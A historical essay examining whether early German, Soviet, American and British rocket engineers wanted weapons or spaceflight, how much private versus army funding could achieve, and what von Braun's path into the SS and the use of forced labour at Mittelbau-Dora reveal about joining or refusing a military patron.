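In 1917, six years before he published his book on spaceflight, Hermann Oberth offered the German armaments ministry a large liquid-fuel rocket. The ministry thought such a rocket impossible and turned him down. Since he wrote to an armaments ministry in the middle of a war, he almost certainly meant it as a weapon. This counts against the detour account, in which the enthusiasts wanted space and put up with weapons to get there.

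Petersen takes the story from a paper that Oberth gave at a congress in 1967. Oberth had a reason to tell it, since it made him the first German to propose something like the V-2. But it also undercut other veterans of German rocketry, who had spent the post-war years insisting that they had never wanted to build weapons, so it is probably true.

### Neufeld and Petersen

Petersen uses the proposal to argue against Neufeld. As he reads it, Neufeld's history of the V-2, *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995), portrays the engineers as independent, opportunistic and apolitical. Petersen thinks this leaves out how the leading men used nationalism to promote their work. They told the public that the rocket would free Germany from the victors of 1918, and he thinks this "conditioned the engineers to look favorably upon cooperation with the German military".

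He thinks the same language won over conservatives, many of whom distrusted modern technology. In December 1923 the *Deutsche Allgemeine Zeitung*, a right-wing newspaper close to German industry, reviewed Oberth's book and found it uplifting that a German engineer had done such work in years of deep distress. Oberth was a Romanian citizen, and he had kept politics out of the book.

The two historians' views are closer than this suggests. Neufeld read Petersen's drafts and gave him the minutes of the 1930 meeting at which Becker argued for the rocket. He told HistoryNet that von Braun had made spaceflight his life's work at sixteen, and that this obsession was why von Braun was willing to "sell his soul to the Nazis". Neufeld also gave weight to von Braun's nationalist upbringing.

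Neufeld and Petersen differ over how much the engineers gave up. Neufeld describes a bargain in which von Braun did what the regime wanted in return for rocket funding. If Petersen is right, engineers who already wanted a strong Germany gave up much less, and the Army did not need to change their minds.

### What they wrote

Oberth returned to weapons in 1929, in *Wege zur Raumschiffahrt* (Paths to Space Travel), an expanded version of his first book. He briefly suggested that rockets could carry poison gas. He also imagined a space station with mirrors that could focus sunlight on the Earth to change the weather or destroy whole cities. An army that wanted the mirrors would have had to pay for spaceflight first, so for Oberth, building weapons did not compete with reaching space.

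Max Valier was a nationalist too, but of a milder kind. The programme for one of his lecture tours, printed around 1927, called spaceflight a "grand work of German spirit and daring". In 1930 he wrote that technical and economic necessity, not "speed mania", drove him to plan a fast rocket link between Berlin and New York. Both texts resemble the way Germans talked about their airships, and neither proposes a weapon.

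Rudolf Nebel, a member of the German rocket society VfR, openly called for a weapon. He had flown fighters in the First World War and claimed to have fixed powder rockets to his biplane in 1916. He belonged to the Stahlhelm, a right-wing veterans' organisation, and supported the conservative German National People's Party. In a handbill that Petersen dates to about 1929, he wrote that Germany was paying its enemies 75 gold marks every second in reparations, and called this slavery for all eternity. "For this, we need a new weapon!" he wrote, claiming that the VfR had been founded to prepare for that goal.

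The claim was false. Siebeneichner (2017), in *Die „Narren von Tegel“* ("The Fools of Tegel"), a study of how the Raketenflugplatz presented itself to the public, quotes the society's 1927 statutes. They gave the society's purpose as making spaceflight a reality, eventually with journeys to neighbouring heavenly bodies. Nebel did not help write them, since he first appeared among the rocket enthusiasts late in 1928.

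Other appeals from the group asked for money on different grounds. In one, the society accused foreign nations of "monstrous efforts" to steal the results of decades of German work, though it was only a few years old itself, and promised to restore Germany's standing "at least in an economic and cultural sense". The appeal headed "Help build the spaceship!" gave visits to other planets as the final goal. In February 1932 a member wrote in the group's newsletter that the nation could surely spend a fraction of what it had squandered in the World War on spaceflight. He clearly took pride in German culture, but it is hard to read his remark as a call to rearm.

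### Nebel's rocket torpedoes

Nebel's pamphlet *Raketen-Torpedos* ("Rocket Torpedoes") is the most warlike text that anyone from the Raketenflugplatz published. In it he promised that a thousand engineers could fight a war in place of an army of millions. Rockets would shoot down aircraft, propel fighter planes, bombard enemy positions and deliver poison gas. Piloted rockets would hit munitions depots, airfields, factories and city districts. A long-range rocket steered by gyroscopes would fly from Berlin to Paris in five minutes, to London in six and to New York in thirty.

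Those times are not far from what a modern missile would need. But when Nebel wrote, the best amateur rockets could climb only about 1.5 kilometres, and nobody could steer one. He also explained how to pay for the weapon, writing that by "disguising and financing the mail rocket" Germany would always be ready to defend itself. He was proposing to use a mail service as cover for a weapon, which is the reverse of the detour account, in which enthusiasts used weapons as cover for building spaceships.

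The pamphlet's value as evidence depends heavily on its date. Petersen dates it to 1927, which would put it before any dealings with the Army. Nebel claimed in his autobiography that he published it in 1932, and Siebeneichner reports that Neufeld dates it to 1934.

Neufeld is very probably right, and Petersen's footnotes support him. They list the pamphlet as number 14 of *Raketenflug*, the group's newsletter, and date number 2 to February 1932 and number 7 to December 1932. At that rate number 14 would have come out early in 1934. By then von Braun had been working at Kummersdorf for more than a year and the Army was shutting the amateurs out. A man who had lost his rocket airfield and wanted to return to rocketry had good reason to promise the government a wonder weapon. The pamphlet is therefore very weak evidence of what the group wanted before the Army came.

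Better-dated evidence shows that Nebel was offering weapons earlier. By 1931 he had sent Becker his memorandum on long-range artillery, and that year he promoted rockets for air defence in a Berlin newspaper. Yet in an interview the same year, he said that the society did not want to fight and saw the rocket as a defensive weapon at most.

Nebel told potential backers whatever he thought would get him money. In 1932 Albert Einstein's son-in-law introduced him to Einstein, a well-known pacifist, and within weeks Nebel asked Einstein for money, without success. Oberth recalled that when the rocket they were building for a film was not ready, Nebel proposed filming a rocket being lowered from a balcony and showing the footage upside down. Siebeneichner thinks Nebel and Oberth turned to military uses whenever other ways of getting support had failed. This fits the society's finances, since it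 depended on members' dues and was down to about 300 members in 1931.

The need for money explains Nebel's interest in weapons better than Oberth's. A few lines about poison gas in Oberth's long technical book would have been an odd way to ask for money, and in 1917 he had no rocket society to fund.

Still, Nebel's colleagues worked beside him for three years while he wrote such things. Their surviving complaints are that he hid the Kummersdorf test from the board, promised what he could not deliver and stole from the society. They do not seem to have objected to the idea of a weapon.

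### Politics at the Raketenflugplatz

Siebeneichner places Nebel, Oberth and von Braun in the nationalist camp, but finds that every eyewitness gives politics a minor role at the site. Some of the military style was practical. Photographs show men in steel helmets crouching behind sandbags, a reasonable precaution near an engine that might explode. When Klaus Riedel wrote to his grandmother in November 1930 that they lived "as in the field", he was explaining why he needed her old mattresses and blankets. Siebeneichner declines to say whether the nationalism was real or put on, since either way it helped to advertise the work.

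Rolf Engel recalled that his friends were half Communists and half National Socialists, which suggests that they did not share a nationalism. He said they argued at communal dinners and on Sundays, but that enthusiasm for rockets always held the group together. If he was right about the numbers, a right-wing programme cannot have prepared them all for the Army. This weakens Petersen's argument but does not refute it, because German Communists also denounced the Versailles Treaty.

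Engel's own career fits Neufeld's picture better. In 1932 he offered a team of specialists to the Soviet Union, and within a few years he had begun what Neufeld, in the subtitle of an article about him, called "A Nazi Career in Rocketry and Repression". He probably did not choose his patrons by their politics.

Arthur Rudolph is the clearest case of a rocket engineer with Nazi convictions before 1933. He joined the Party and the SA in 1931, carried a banner at rallies and sang the Nazi anthem. After the war he said he had feared a Communist revolution. But when he needed money for an engine, he asked private firms as readily as the SA. Petersen warns against reading ideology into these requests, since he thinks a committed SA man would have found big business repugnant. He concludes that Rudolph was simply looking for money, which is very close to the opportunism he faults Neufeld for stressing.

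The group's dealings with foreigners also fit badly with a plan to build a secret weapon. Nebel had complained in his handbill that foreigners were stealing German results, yet in April 1931 his group let Edward Pendray, a founder of the American Interplanetary Society, study the test stand at the Raketenflugplatz. Pendray published a detailed description of it the next month. In January 1934 Philip Cleator of the British Interplanetary Society signed an agreement with Willy Ley on mutual help. Siebeneichner points out that this agreement was only symbolic, since the VfR was already falling apart, and that all these societies were short of money and needed friends. But men who thought of the rocket mainly as a weapon would hardly have shown an American how they tested engines.

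Nebel, the loudest nationalist among the engineers, refused Becker's terms, while von Braun accepted them. Petersen notes the irony that Nebel could not work with the institution that most clearly echoed his own views. This suggests that nationalism was not what drew the engineers to the Army, but the evidence is weak because the Army also chose its men. Becker wanted people who could keep quiet and record measurements, and Nebel could do neither. Nationalism explains fairly well why hardly anyone in the group objected to the Army, but it explains much less about who joined or when.

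### GIRD and the language of defence

The motives of the Soviet enthusiasts are harder to separate, because GIRD belonged to a defence society and got most of its money from the Red Army. A GIRD engineer who wrote about defence might have meant it, written what the office that paid him expected to read, or done both while hoping to get to Mars.

The need for money shaped what people wrote. Soviet engineers could apply only to state offices, and the GDL's reports on German progress show how readily they exaggerated. According to Siddiqi, the amateur clubs offered weapons only after their first requests had failed, which suggests that military uses came second. The 1924 society's programme did mention military uses, but only as one item among several.

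Space enthusiasm did not have to be secret, though. Osoaviakhim, the defence society, had asked for the lectures on interplanetary flight in Baku, which had a flourishing community of space enthusiasts, according to RussianSpaceWeb. GIRD could also serve both military and space aims with one machine, as it did with rocket 09. In his ledger entry on its first flight, Korolev mentioned neither artillery nor space.

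Friedrich Tsander's motives are the clearest, because he left his factory job to design a spaceship years before any army office paid him. He died in March 1933, six months before the merger, so he never had to choose between his spaceship and the institute's powder rockets.

Korolev's aims overlapped more with the military's. He wanted to build a rocket-powered aeroplane, which might one day fight for the air force or carry a pilot into the stratosphere. His line in the newsletter that Soviet rockets "must conquer space" is better evidence of his hopes than a request for funds would be, because he wrote it for his colleagues. So is his work at RNII, where he kept pursuing a rocket plane although the institute's founding terms had left it out. Someone who mainly wanted to arm the Red Army would have backed the powder rockets, which were nearly ready. But Korolev does not seem to have minded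 building weapons, and he spent years on winged missiles.

Some GIRD members very likely cared about defence for its own sake. Most were young and had grown up under a government that constantly warned of foreign attack. The GDL's founder, Nikolai Tikhomirov, more clearly wanted weapons from the start, but he was never a spaceflight enthusiast.

### Sharing, tolerating and hiding

Engineers who take a patron's money, in AI or any other field, may share the patron's aims, tolerate them, or hide their own. These attitudes are hard to tell apart while all the engineers are building what the patron ordered. The differences show when the orders change or the money stops. An engineer who shares the aim carries on alone, while one who only tolerates it needs some reason to stay. One with a hidden aim will work on it when nobody is watching.

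Oberth shared the German Army's aims in 1917, and in 1929 he still saw nothing wrong with them. Nebel shared them too, as far as anyone can tell. His talk of casting off slavery resembles Colonel Karlewski's hope, in December 1930, that a new invention would bring "rapid liberation". But Nebel would not accept the Army's supervision, which shows that an army can agree with a man about a weapon's purpose and still not control him.

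Von Braun mostly tolerated weapons work, with little difficulty. Petersen thinks he joined the Raketenflugplatz for space travel and that its nationalist advertising did not bother him. The equipment at Kummersdorf impressed him, including cameras for tracking shells and other instruments he had not known existed. In the memoir with the line about the golden cow, he compared his group to the early aeroplane builders, who in most countries had tried to get money from the military. Siebeneichner connects this with the hard-headed attitude, common in Weimar Germany, that morality in a crisis came down to tactics. If so, von Braun's attitude was less unusual than his later fame suggests.

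In 1932, few of the German enthusiasts had to hide their interest in spaceflight. Becker knew he was hiring from a spaceflight society, which had needed the defence ministry's permission to use the Raketenflugplatz. By 1944, however, that interest could lead to arrest, as it did for von Braun.

Korolev came closer to hiding his aims in the 1930s, when he worked on pilotless missiles because they were easier to present as weapons. Glushko also accepted weapons work, but he had published writing about the Moon, so he can hardly have kept his interest secret. Tsander did not try to hide his.

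Most of the others, such as the unpaid craftsmen at Reinickendorf, cannot be placed, because they left hardly any testimony.

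## Whether rockets could have been developed without an army

An engineer who disliked weapons might still have worked for an army if nobody else could pay for a large rocket. The detour account depends on the army having been the only possible funder. Dornberger argued in his 1962 paper that neither private industry nor a civilian government would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on an idea that promised no profit in the foreseeable future. He was defending his old employer, so his claim needs to be checked against what private money did pay for.

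### The size of the gap

In 1941 Oberth proposed a single-stage rocket with a range of 200 miles and asked for $10,000 to develop it. By Dornberger's account, he did not know that the Army was already building one with a range of 156 miles. The Army spent 300 million marks on setting up and running its part of Peenemünde, which had about 17,000 staff at its peak. At the official rate of about 2.5 marks to the dollar, that comes to $120 million, or 12,000 times what Oberth had asked for. (The German government fixed that rate and controlled currency trading, so the dollar figure is rough.)

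Oberth had been underestimating the cost of rockets for years. In 1926, according to Winter, he told Valier that about 9,000 marks would cover all the preliminary tests for a rocket plane and for simple rockets carrying instruments. The founders of the VfR hoped to raise 200,000 marks for a spacecraft. The Army spent 1,500 times that amount on Peenemünde without producing one.

Engine size explains much of the difference between the amateurs' work and the army's. In July 1930 a government chemical institute tested Oberth's engine, which burned 7 kilograms of petrol and liquid oxygen in 90 seconds and gave about 7 kilograms of thrust. The A-4 needed 25 tonnes of thrust for 65 seconds. Thrust is exhaust speed multiplied by the mass of gas expelled each second, so at an exhaust speed of about 2 kilometres per second, the A-4's engine had to burn some 120 kilograms of propellant every second.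 A full run used about 8 tonnes, more than a thousand times as much as the test of Oberth's engine. Flasks of oxygen from a friendly manufacturer could not supply tests of that size. Peenemünde had its own oxygen plants, twelve big test stands and a wind tunnel, on a site of about 18 square miles.

The 300 million marks also paid for work that a spaceflight enthusiast did not need. Peenemünde made some 60,000 design changes to prepare the A-4 for mass production, and trained the soldiers who would fire the rocket. A patron who only wanted to send instruments to the upper atmosphere could have saved most of that money.

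But the Army could also supply people no private patron could have hired. In November 1939 Hitler took Peenemünde off the priority list, which cut off its supply of workers and materials. Dornberger asked the Army's commander-in-chief for soldiers with engineering training from front-line units, and eventually received about 4,000. They did civilian jobs for civilian pay inside the centre.

### Private money in Germany

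Several businesses paid for rockets in Germany before the Army did, but most of them wanted publicity. Opel's money for Valier went into rocket cars. Winter thinks Friedrich Sander, who made the powder rockets for those cars, also secretly flew a liquid-fuel rocket in April 1929, nearly two years before anyone in Europe claimed to have done so.

The film company Ufa wanted a rocket nearly 14 metres long to publicise *Frau im Mond*. It settled for a 2.1-metre one, which Oberth had about three months to build. By Nebel's account, Ufa paid him 600 marks a month, twice what the Army later paid von Braun. The VfR got some tools and an iron launching stand from the project, but no further money.

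Hugo Hückel, who made hats and owned an aluminium factory, was the closest the German amateurs had to a steady patron. He first sent the VfR 250 marks, then 500 marks a month, on condition that the group spend it only on experiments. He also paid for the rockets that Johannes Winkler, the VfR's first president, built on his own. Winter dates Winkler's first flight to 21 February 1931. According to other accounts, the rocket rose only three metres that day and made its real flight on 14 March, when it landed about 200 metres away. Winkler's second rocket exploded within seconds of ignition in October 1932, in front of invited officials. Even so, his work led the aircraft maker Junkers to sign a contract for rockets to help heavy seaplanes take off. Heylandt's was therefore not the only German firm interested in liquid-fuel rockets, although Junkers wanted a much smaller engine than the Army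 eventually did.

The amateurs did a lot with little money. Willy Ley wrote that the first Repulsor had cost only eight dollars, and he counted 87 flights and more than 270 ground tests by May 1932. But even this private effort at Reinickendorf relied partly on the state. The tax office let the group buy petrol free of duty, at 6 pfennigs a litre instead of 16, and a government scheme for the unemployed paid small allowances to some of the workers.

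The Depression ended most of this support. A large Austrian bank, the Credit-Anstalt, failed in 1931, and early the next year six million Germans were out of work. Hückel and the other wealthy donors no longer felt secure enough to give, and soon stopped. The group had already been looking for money elsewhere. In October 1931 it wrote to a Buick dealer in Boston, offering him a travelling rocket exhibition for $500, apparently without result. A man who called himself Senior Engineer Richter offered to raise money from companies for Nebel. He kept everything he collected for three months, until Nebel found out that Richter had been in prison for marriage fraud. That November, Ley wrote to an American friend, "We have now no money and we had also no money before," and added that the Austrian rocket society in Vienna had even less.

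Ley's joke was close to the truth, since the sums had been small before the crisis too. Hückel's 500 marks a month would not have covered two salaries at the 300 marks the Army paid von Braun. Magdeburg put up money for a man-carrying rocket in 1933, after the worst of the slump, and again it was for a show. Winter puts the contract at 25,000 marks, less than the 35,000 in other accounts, with another 15,000 for a public holiday on the day of the flight. The state railway, the tram company, insurers and the chamber of commerce pledged money, hoping the launch would draw tourists.

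Paying for a spectacle on a fixed date is a poor way to fund research, because the engineers have to build what the crowd will see before they understand how it works. This happened to Oberth in 1929 and to Nebel in 1933. Private donors might have been better patrons once the economy recovered, but by then the Army had stopped nearly everyone else from building rockets.

### Goddard and the Guggenheims

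Robert Goddard had a generous private patron and no army to interfere with him for most of the 1930s. *Celestial Visions* (Hajramezan, 2021), a thesis on the origins of American spaceflight, traces his finances. Goddard taught physics at Clark University in Massachusetts, and in 1917 the Smithsonian Institution granted him $5,000, paid in instalments. In 1920 he told newspapers that a public subscription of $50,000 to $100,000 would be useful, but he waited about ten years for money on that scale.

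In July 1929 one of Goddard's rockets crashed, and the newspaper reports caught the attention of the aviator Charles Lindbergh. Lindbergh was a friend of Harry Guggenheim, whose family already funded aeronautics at several universities, and the Guggenheims gave Goddard $100,000 over four years. In 1930 Goddard moved to Roswell, New Mexico, where he worked for the rest of the decade except between 1932 and 1934. Hajramezan calls him the best-funded scientist of his time.

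Goddard's work still stayed small. Winter describes him as working with only a handful of assistants. He kept his 1926 flight quiet for ten years, and the paper that finally described it gave other builders little they could use. Siddiqi, following a recent biographer, adds that Goddard sought press coverage because he thought it would attract patrons. He publicized his hopes but not his results, which made it hard for other engineers to help him or build on his work. Hajramezan also blames his unsystematic way of developing rockets.

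Goddard's case is good evidence that one secretive man spending $25,000 a year would not produce a large rocket. It is much weaker evidence about what a well-run private team could have done with the same money, because nobody gave such a team the money. In 1942 Goddard moved to Annapolis to build take-off rockets for the Navy, having approached the armed forces himself for funds.

### From the American Rocket Society to the Navy

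The American Rocket Society managed to work as a team on almost no money, funded mainly by members' fees. A dozen people, most of them contributors to a science fiction magazine, founded it in April 1930 as the American Interplanetary Society. It took the more sober name in 1934, partly to gain respectability, and had flown two rockets by the end of that year.

The society's main achievement was the first American rocket engine to use its fuel as the coolant. James Wyld, a mechanical engineer who joined in 1935, designed it after translating an article by Eugen Sänger, an Austrian who had been running cooled rocket engines in Vienna. It ran successfully on the society's test stand in 1938. Overheating was one of the central problems of liquid-fuel rockets, and Wyld solved it for the United States as a hobbyist, without a military contract.

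Wyld had no customer for the engine until the United States went to war. In 1941 he and three other members, John Shesta, Hugh Pierce and Lovell Lawrence, founded Reaction Motors to make take-off rockets for the Navy. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the founders moved into a former club and tested their engines at an isolated spot in Franklin Lakes, New Jersey. The company grew from four people to 55 in 1945 and 473 in 1947. In October of that year, one of its engines powered the first aircraft to fly faster than sound.

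Unlike AGI developers today, hardly any rocket group before the war had a product that customers would buy. Reaction Motors later had one, but its main buyers were military. Given the company's wartime work, Hajramezan thinks it unlikely that all its employees shared the founders' interest in other planets.

### Caltech

The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) group took military money earlier than Wyld did. Frank Malina, a graduate student, started it in 1936 with John Parsons, a self-taught chemist, and Edward Forman, a mechanic. Malina wanted to build a rocket for exploring the upper atmosphere. Theodore von Kármán, who ran the aeronautics laboratory, approved the project but could not find money for it. For three years the men worked unpaid, mostly at night and at weekends, and used their own money to buy equipment, some of it second-hand.

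In 1937 Weld Arnold, a meteorologist, promised $1,000 to the rocket group at the GALCIT aeronautics laboratory. Malina (1959) quotes his own account of the offer from that time in *Funding in the early days of GALCIT*, a letter to a historian. Arnold joined the group and brought the first $100 in one- and five-dollar bills wrapped in newspaper. By 1938 the group had an engine that ran for a minute and gave five pounds of thrust.

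The group gained a possible commercial customer in August 1938, when the Consolidated Aircraft Company in San Diego asked about rockets to help large flying boats take off. Malina wrote a report for the company. Two months later a senior officer from US Army Ordnance visited Caltech and told the group he saw little chance of using rockets as weapons, although the equivalent office in Germany had been building a missile for two years.

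The US Army's airmen were more interested. According to *Research and Development at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, GALCIT*, an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science*, General H. H. Arnold, the head of the Air Corps, took the matter to a committee of the National Academy of Sciences in December 1938. The Academy gave the group $1,000 for a study. Malina and his colleagues then asked for $100,000 for the year beginning July 1939 and got $10,000. Von Kármán recalled that an officer had asked him whether he honestly believed the Air Corps should spend even that much on rockets.

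Air Corps money changed what the group built. The Corps did not want to handle liquid oxygen at airfields, so the engineers turned to nitric acid, as Glushko had in Leningrad. The acid burned so unevenly with petrol that engines sometimes exploded. Early in 1942 Malina suggested replacing the petrol with aniline, a toxic liquid that catches fire as soon as it touches the acid, and the engine ran reliably. The group later moved to hydrazine, another self-igniting fuel, which engines on the Apollo spacecraft used.

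In 1942 the Caltech group flew an A-20A aircraft with two liquid-fuel engines of 1,000 pounds of thrust each, and Germany's A-4 flew with an engine of about 55,000 pounds. In 1943 the Caltech project had about 85 people, and Peenemünde had 200 times as many. The project became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in 1944, the year the US Army gave it the country's first research programme on long-range missiles. By 1946 it had around 400 staff. Malina later wrote that the war forced the group to put off its plans for high-altitude research and spaceflight for several years.

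### Britain

The British Interplanetary Society, founded in 1933, kept clear of the armed forces and never built a rocket. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of how space became a matter of American foreign policy, attributes the lack of rockets to the Explosives Act of 1875, which prohibited private tests of liquid-fuel rockets in the United Kingdom. The members turned to design studies instead. By 1939 they had designed a ship to land on the Moon, powered by many small solid-fuel rockets, and had built an optical device for seeing out of the ship while it spun.

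The law was probably not the only obstacle. Arthur "Val" Cleaver, an engine designer who chaired the society after the war, recalled that building hardware "was too expensive for England to undertake." Since American amateurs built engines on members' fees, Cleaver must have meant something much bigger than a test engine. The society did well as a place for discussion, growing from 250 members in 1946 to 2,500 in 1953. In 1947 Cleaver told its members that only a federation of states, perhaps even a world government, could gather the resources for travel between planets. Cleaver therefore agreed with Dornberger that private money would not be enough, though he hoped for a very different public funder.

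### How large a rocket needed an army

The main grants compare as follows in dollars, at about 4.2 marks to the dollar before the spring of 1933 and 2.5 afterwards.

| Who paid whom | Sum | Dollars a year, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Hückel to the VfR, around 1931 | 500 marks a month | 1,400 |
| Magdeburg to Nebel, 1933 | 25,000 marks for one rocket | 6,000 |
| US Army Air Corps to Caltech, 1939–40 | $10,000 for a year | 10,000 |
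| The Guggenheims to Goddard, from 1930 | $100,000 over four years | 25,000 |
| German Army to Peenemünde, 1936–45 | 300 million marks | 14 million |

Before Peenemünde, a large aircraft firm or a rich foundation could have funded a programme the size of the German Army's. At the end of 1935 the Army's programme had about 80 people. If each earned von Braun's starting pay of 300 marks a month, their wages came to about $115,000 a year, less than five times Goddard's grant, though test stands and materials cost extra. Those 80 people developed engines with about 1.5 tonnes of thrust. They also had two advantages over the VfR that cost little. Their income was steady, and Becker did not want a spectacle by a fixed date.

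No private patron of the time could have paid for the A-4. Even if nine-tenths of the 300 million marks went on things that only a weapon needed, the remaining $12 million would still be 120 times Goddard's entire grant. Private customers also had no use for such a powerful engine. Junkers and Consolidated wanted to shorten the take-off of heavy aircraft, which takes a few hundred or a few thousand pounds of thrust. Scientists who wanted to measure the upper atmosphere needed more, but far less than 25 tonnes. In the 1930s, the only use anyone had for a rocket that could carry a tonne for 250 kilometres was bombing cities.

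Dornberger compared the rocket to the aeroplane, which he said had boomed only once armed forces wanted it to carry weapons. But the Wright brothers paid for the first aeroplane with money from their bicycle business. Similarly, private and amateur groups flew small liquid-fuel rockets and cooled their engines before armed forces paid for bigger ones.

The United States in the 1930s is the nearest thing to a test of rocket development without an army, because its armed forces mostly ignored rockets until 1938. Between 1930 and 1938, the richest country in the world produced Goddard's rockets, the society's two flights, Wyld's engine and a Caltech motor with five pounds of thrust. At that rate, nobody there would have had an A-4 by 1942, or for a long time after. But the Depression covered most of those years, so the American record is weaker evidence of what private groups might have managed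 in the 1950s.

A government might eventually have paid for a large rocket through a civilian agency. The United States did in the 1960s, although NASA started with engineers and engines that the armed forces had already paid for. No government tried this in the 1930s, so any date is a guess. Military money did not guarantee a large rocket either, since RNII's liquid-fuel rockets stayed small.

This matters for von Braun's defence of his choice to join the Army. When he joined in November 1932, he needed a salary, a proper test stand and a few years without having to please a crowd, not 300 million marks. A private firm could in principle have provided these, although none had offered in that worst year of the Depression. By 1936, when he did need an army's money, the Army had already closed off other ways of working on rockets in Germany.

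## What it cost to refuse and what it cost to join

By November 1944, twelve years after he joined the German Army's rocket programme, von Braun was a major in the SS, the Nazi organisation under Heinrich Himmler that ran the concentration camps. He had spent ten days in Gestapo custody, and camp prisoners were building his missile in underground tunnels. His defenders say that he could have refused only at the start, before he understood what he was joining. That defence depends on whether an engineer could turn the Army down in 1932, whether he could leave by about 1937, and whether he could influence how others used his work after that. The experiences of the men who stayed outside the Army's programme show the consequences of refusing.

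### The men who stayed outside

Rudolf Nebel suffered no consequences at first for rejecting Karl Becker's terms in 1932. After the Nazis took power, the Army shut down private rocketry and the Gestapo briefly arrested him. The Army later paid for his patent, but he never worked on its rockets.

Klaus Riedel had refused too, and his years at Siemens show that a rocket engineer could still earn a living in Germany without building weapons. But he could not build rockets at Siemens, and in 1937 he joined von Braun at Peenemünde. The Gestapo arrested him along with von Braun and other colleagues in March 1944, and he died in a car accident that August.

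Willy Ley had nothing the Army wanted, because he was a writer who had served the German rocket society VfR with articles, lectures and letters to enthusiasts abroad, all of which the Army wanted to stop. In 1935 he left for the United States by way of Britain and made his living writing about rockets. He gave up his country, but nobody in German rocketry seems to have offered him a job to refuse.

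Hermann Oberth would probably have accepted an offer, since he had proposed a large rocket to the armaments ministry in 1917. For years the Army made none, because he was a Romanian citizen teaching at a school in Transylvania and Ordnance did not want a foreigner near its secrets. In 1938 he got a research contract in Vienna, which gave him some rocket work and kept him from doing any for another country. Oberth later said that when he asked to go home, officials told him he knew too much and had to become a German citizen or go to a concentration camp. His account is the only evidence for this, but he did become a citizen in 1941, and the Army then brought him to Peenemünde under a false name. Other engineers had already designed the A-4, and he had little to do. In 1943 he left to work on a powder rocket for shooting down aircraft.

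Rolf Engel looked hardest for another patron. The Soviet Union did not take up his offer of a team of specialists, so he tried to start a rocket group in Dessau, where Junkers built aircraft. The police arrested him in 1933, by his own account because the Army wanted him out of the way. The main study of his career is Neufeld's article "Rolf Engel vs. the German Army". Engel eventually escaped the Army's control, but only by working for a far worse organisation, the SS, which the Army could not push aside. During the war he ran a rocket station for the SS on the Baltic coast.

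None of these men died because he stayed out, and the arrests of Nebel and Engel were short. But they lost the chance to build large rockets, and Ley also lost his home. Refusing had few consequences in 1932 and serious ones from 1933, though an engineer who was willing to do other work could still refuse. None of the five seems to have stayed out because he objected to weapons, so we cannot tell from their treatment what would have happened to an engineer who openly did.

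### From the Army to the SS

The Army's terms changed as the Nazis grew stronger. In 1934 Dornberger hired Arthur Rudolph on condition that he leave the SA, a Nazi paramilitary force, though Petersen notes that Rudolph could remain in the Party. In 1940 Dornberger advised von Braun to join another, the SS, which the Army was by then worried about offending.

Secrecy also mattered more at Peenemünde than it had at Kummersdorf. The new centre was among the country's most closely guarded secrets, and Petersen thinks this made the engineers feel privileged to know about the project and aware that the authorities were watching them. Secrecy also kept them away from people who might have questioned the work.

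According to Neufeld's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazis*, von Braun belonged to an SS riding group in Berlin as a student in 1933 and 1934, when Nazi organisations were pressing students to take part. In 1937 he received a letter asking him to join the Nazi Party. Membership required little of him and a refusal might have hurt his career, so he joined. Walter Riedel, the designer from Heylandt's firm, joined the same year, when the Party reopened to new members after a three-year break. This suggests the letter was part of a general recruiting drive.

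In the spring of 1940 an SS man brought von Braun an invitation from Himmler to become an SS officer. Dornberger told von Braun that refusing would be politically awkward for the missile programme, and von Braun accepted. By 1943 he was a Sturmbannführer, the equivalent of a major. Neufeld thinks von Braun could probably have made excuses. He told HistoryNet that people in the Third Reich could get out of such things by saying they did not have the time, but he doubted that von Braun ever considered it.

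Neufeld describes how the regime generally worked and does not name anyone at Peenemünde who turned Himmler down. A man in charge of thousands of people and a secret weapon may have found it harder to say he had no time than a village schoolteacher would. But by von Braun's own account, Dornberger warned him that refusing would cause trouble for the programme, not that he would be in danger, so he seems to have joined the SS to protect his rocket.

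Von Braun knew by March 1936 that he was building a weapon, because he was at the meeting where Dornberger specified the A-4 as one. Neufeld, interviewed by Tedeschi for *How Much Did Wernher von Braun Know, and When Did He Know It?* in a Smithsonian magazine, said that von Braun knew this from the very early days. Hawkins (2010) therefore cannot be right when he writes, in *Dreams Of Space Shift To Threat Of Weapons* on the US Army's website, that until 1944 von Braun was convinced his contract was for a rocket to go into space.

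If his own later account is true, von Braun made the clearest refusal of his career in February 1944, when Himmler invited him to leave the Army and work directly for the SS and he politely declined. The Gestapo arrested him in March for his remarks about defeat and spaceships. Dornberger and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, got him out after ten days by testifying that the V-2 programme could not do without him. Neufeld believes that the arrest, more than anything else, turned von Braun against the regime, but writes that he carried on working "day and night" with total commitment.

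The SS gained its hold on the programme mainly by supplying prisoners to build the missile. Mackowski's review of Neufeld's biography, *Von Braun* (2008), says the Army and Speer kept Himmler from controlling the rocket's design or its engineers. But in July 1944 Army officers tried to kill Hitler, who then put Himmler in command of the Army's forces at home, including Army Ordnance. An SS general, Hans Kammler, took charge of firing the V-2s. Becker, who had offered von Braun the job in 1932, had shot himself in 1940 after Hitler blamed Ordnance for a shortage of munitions. Von Braun had found Becker broad-minded and may well have been right, but by 1944 Becker's broad-mindedness no longer protected anybody.

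### The prisoners at Mittelbau-Dora

After the war the engineers blamed Hitler, Himmler and the SS for the use of forced labour. Historians have since found documents that implicate the engineers, and the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Engineers* lists the main documents. On 12 April 1943 Rudolph, by then the chief production engineer, recommended that Peenemünde use prisoners from SS camps, as an aircraft factory he had visited already did. The first prisoners arrived on 17 June. British bombers hit Peenemünde in August, and on the 25th von Braun chaired a staff meeting that recommended building the missile underground with camp labour.

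Neufeld describes the move underground as a decision by Hitler and Himmler, and says von Braun had not been part of decisions about camp labour until then. Both accounts could be true if the engineers recommended what their leaders were already deciding. Even so, that meeting makes it hard to claim that the SS forced prisoners on unwilling engineers. Labour was very short because the war in the East was taking so many men, and Rudolph and his colleagues saw prisoners as a solution.

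The factory, the Mittelwerk, occupied tunnels near Nordhausen in central Germany. Its workers came from the Dora camp, which later became the centre of a larger complex, Mittelbau-Dora. The SS had not built proper barracks above ground by the first winter, so three to four thousand prisoners lived in the tunnels. They slept on bare rock or straw, with no sanitation and almost no drinking water. Neufeld told HistoryNet that dozens died each day, mostly from diarrhoea and lung disease, and that about 3,000 died in the winter of 1943–44. The SS kept bringing in more prisoners, so the dead came from a larger group than the number living in the tunnels at any one time.

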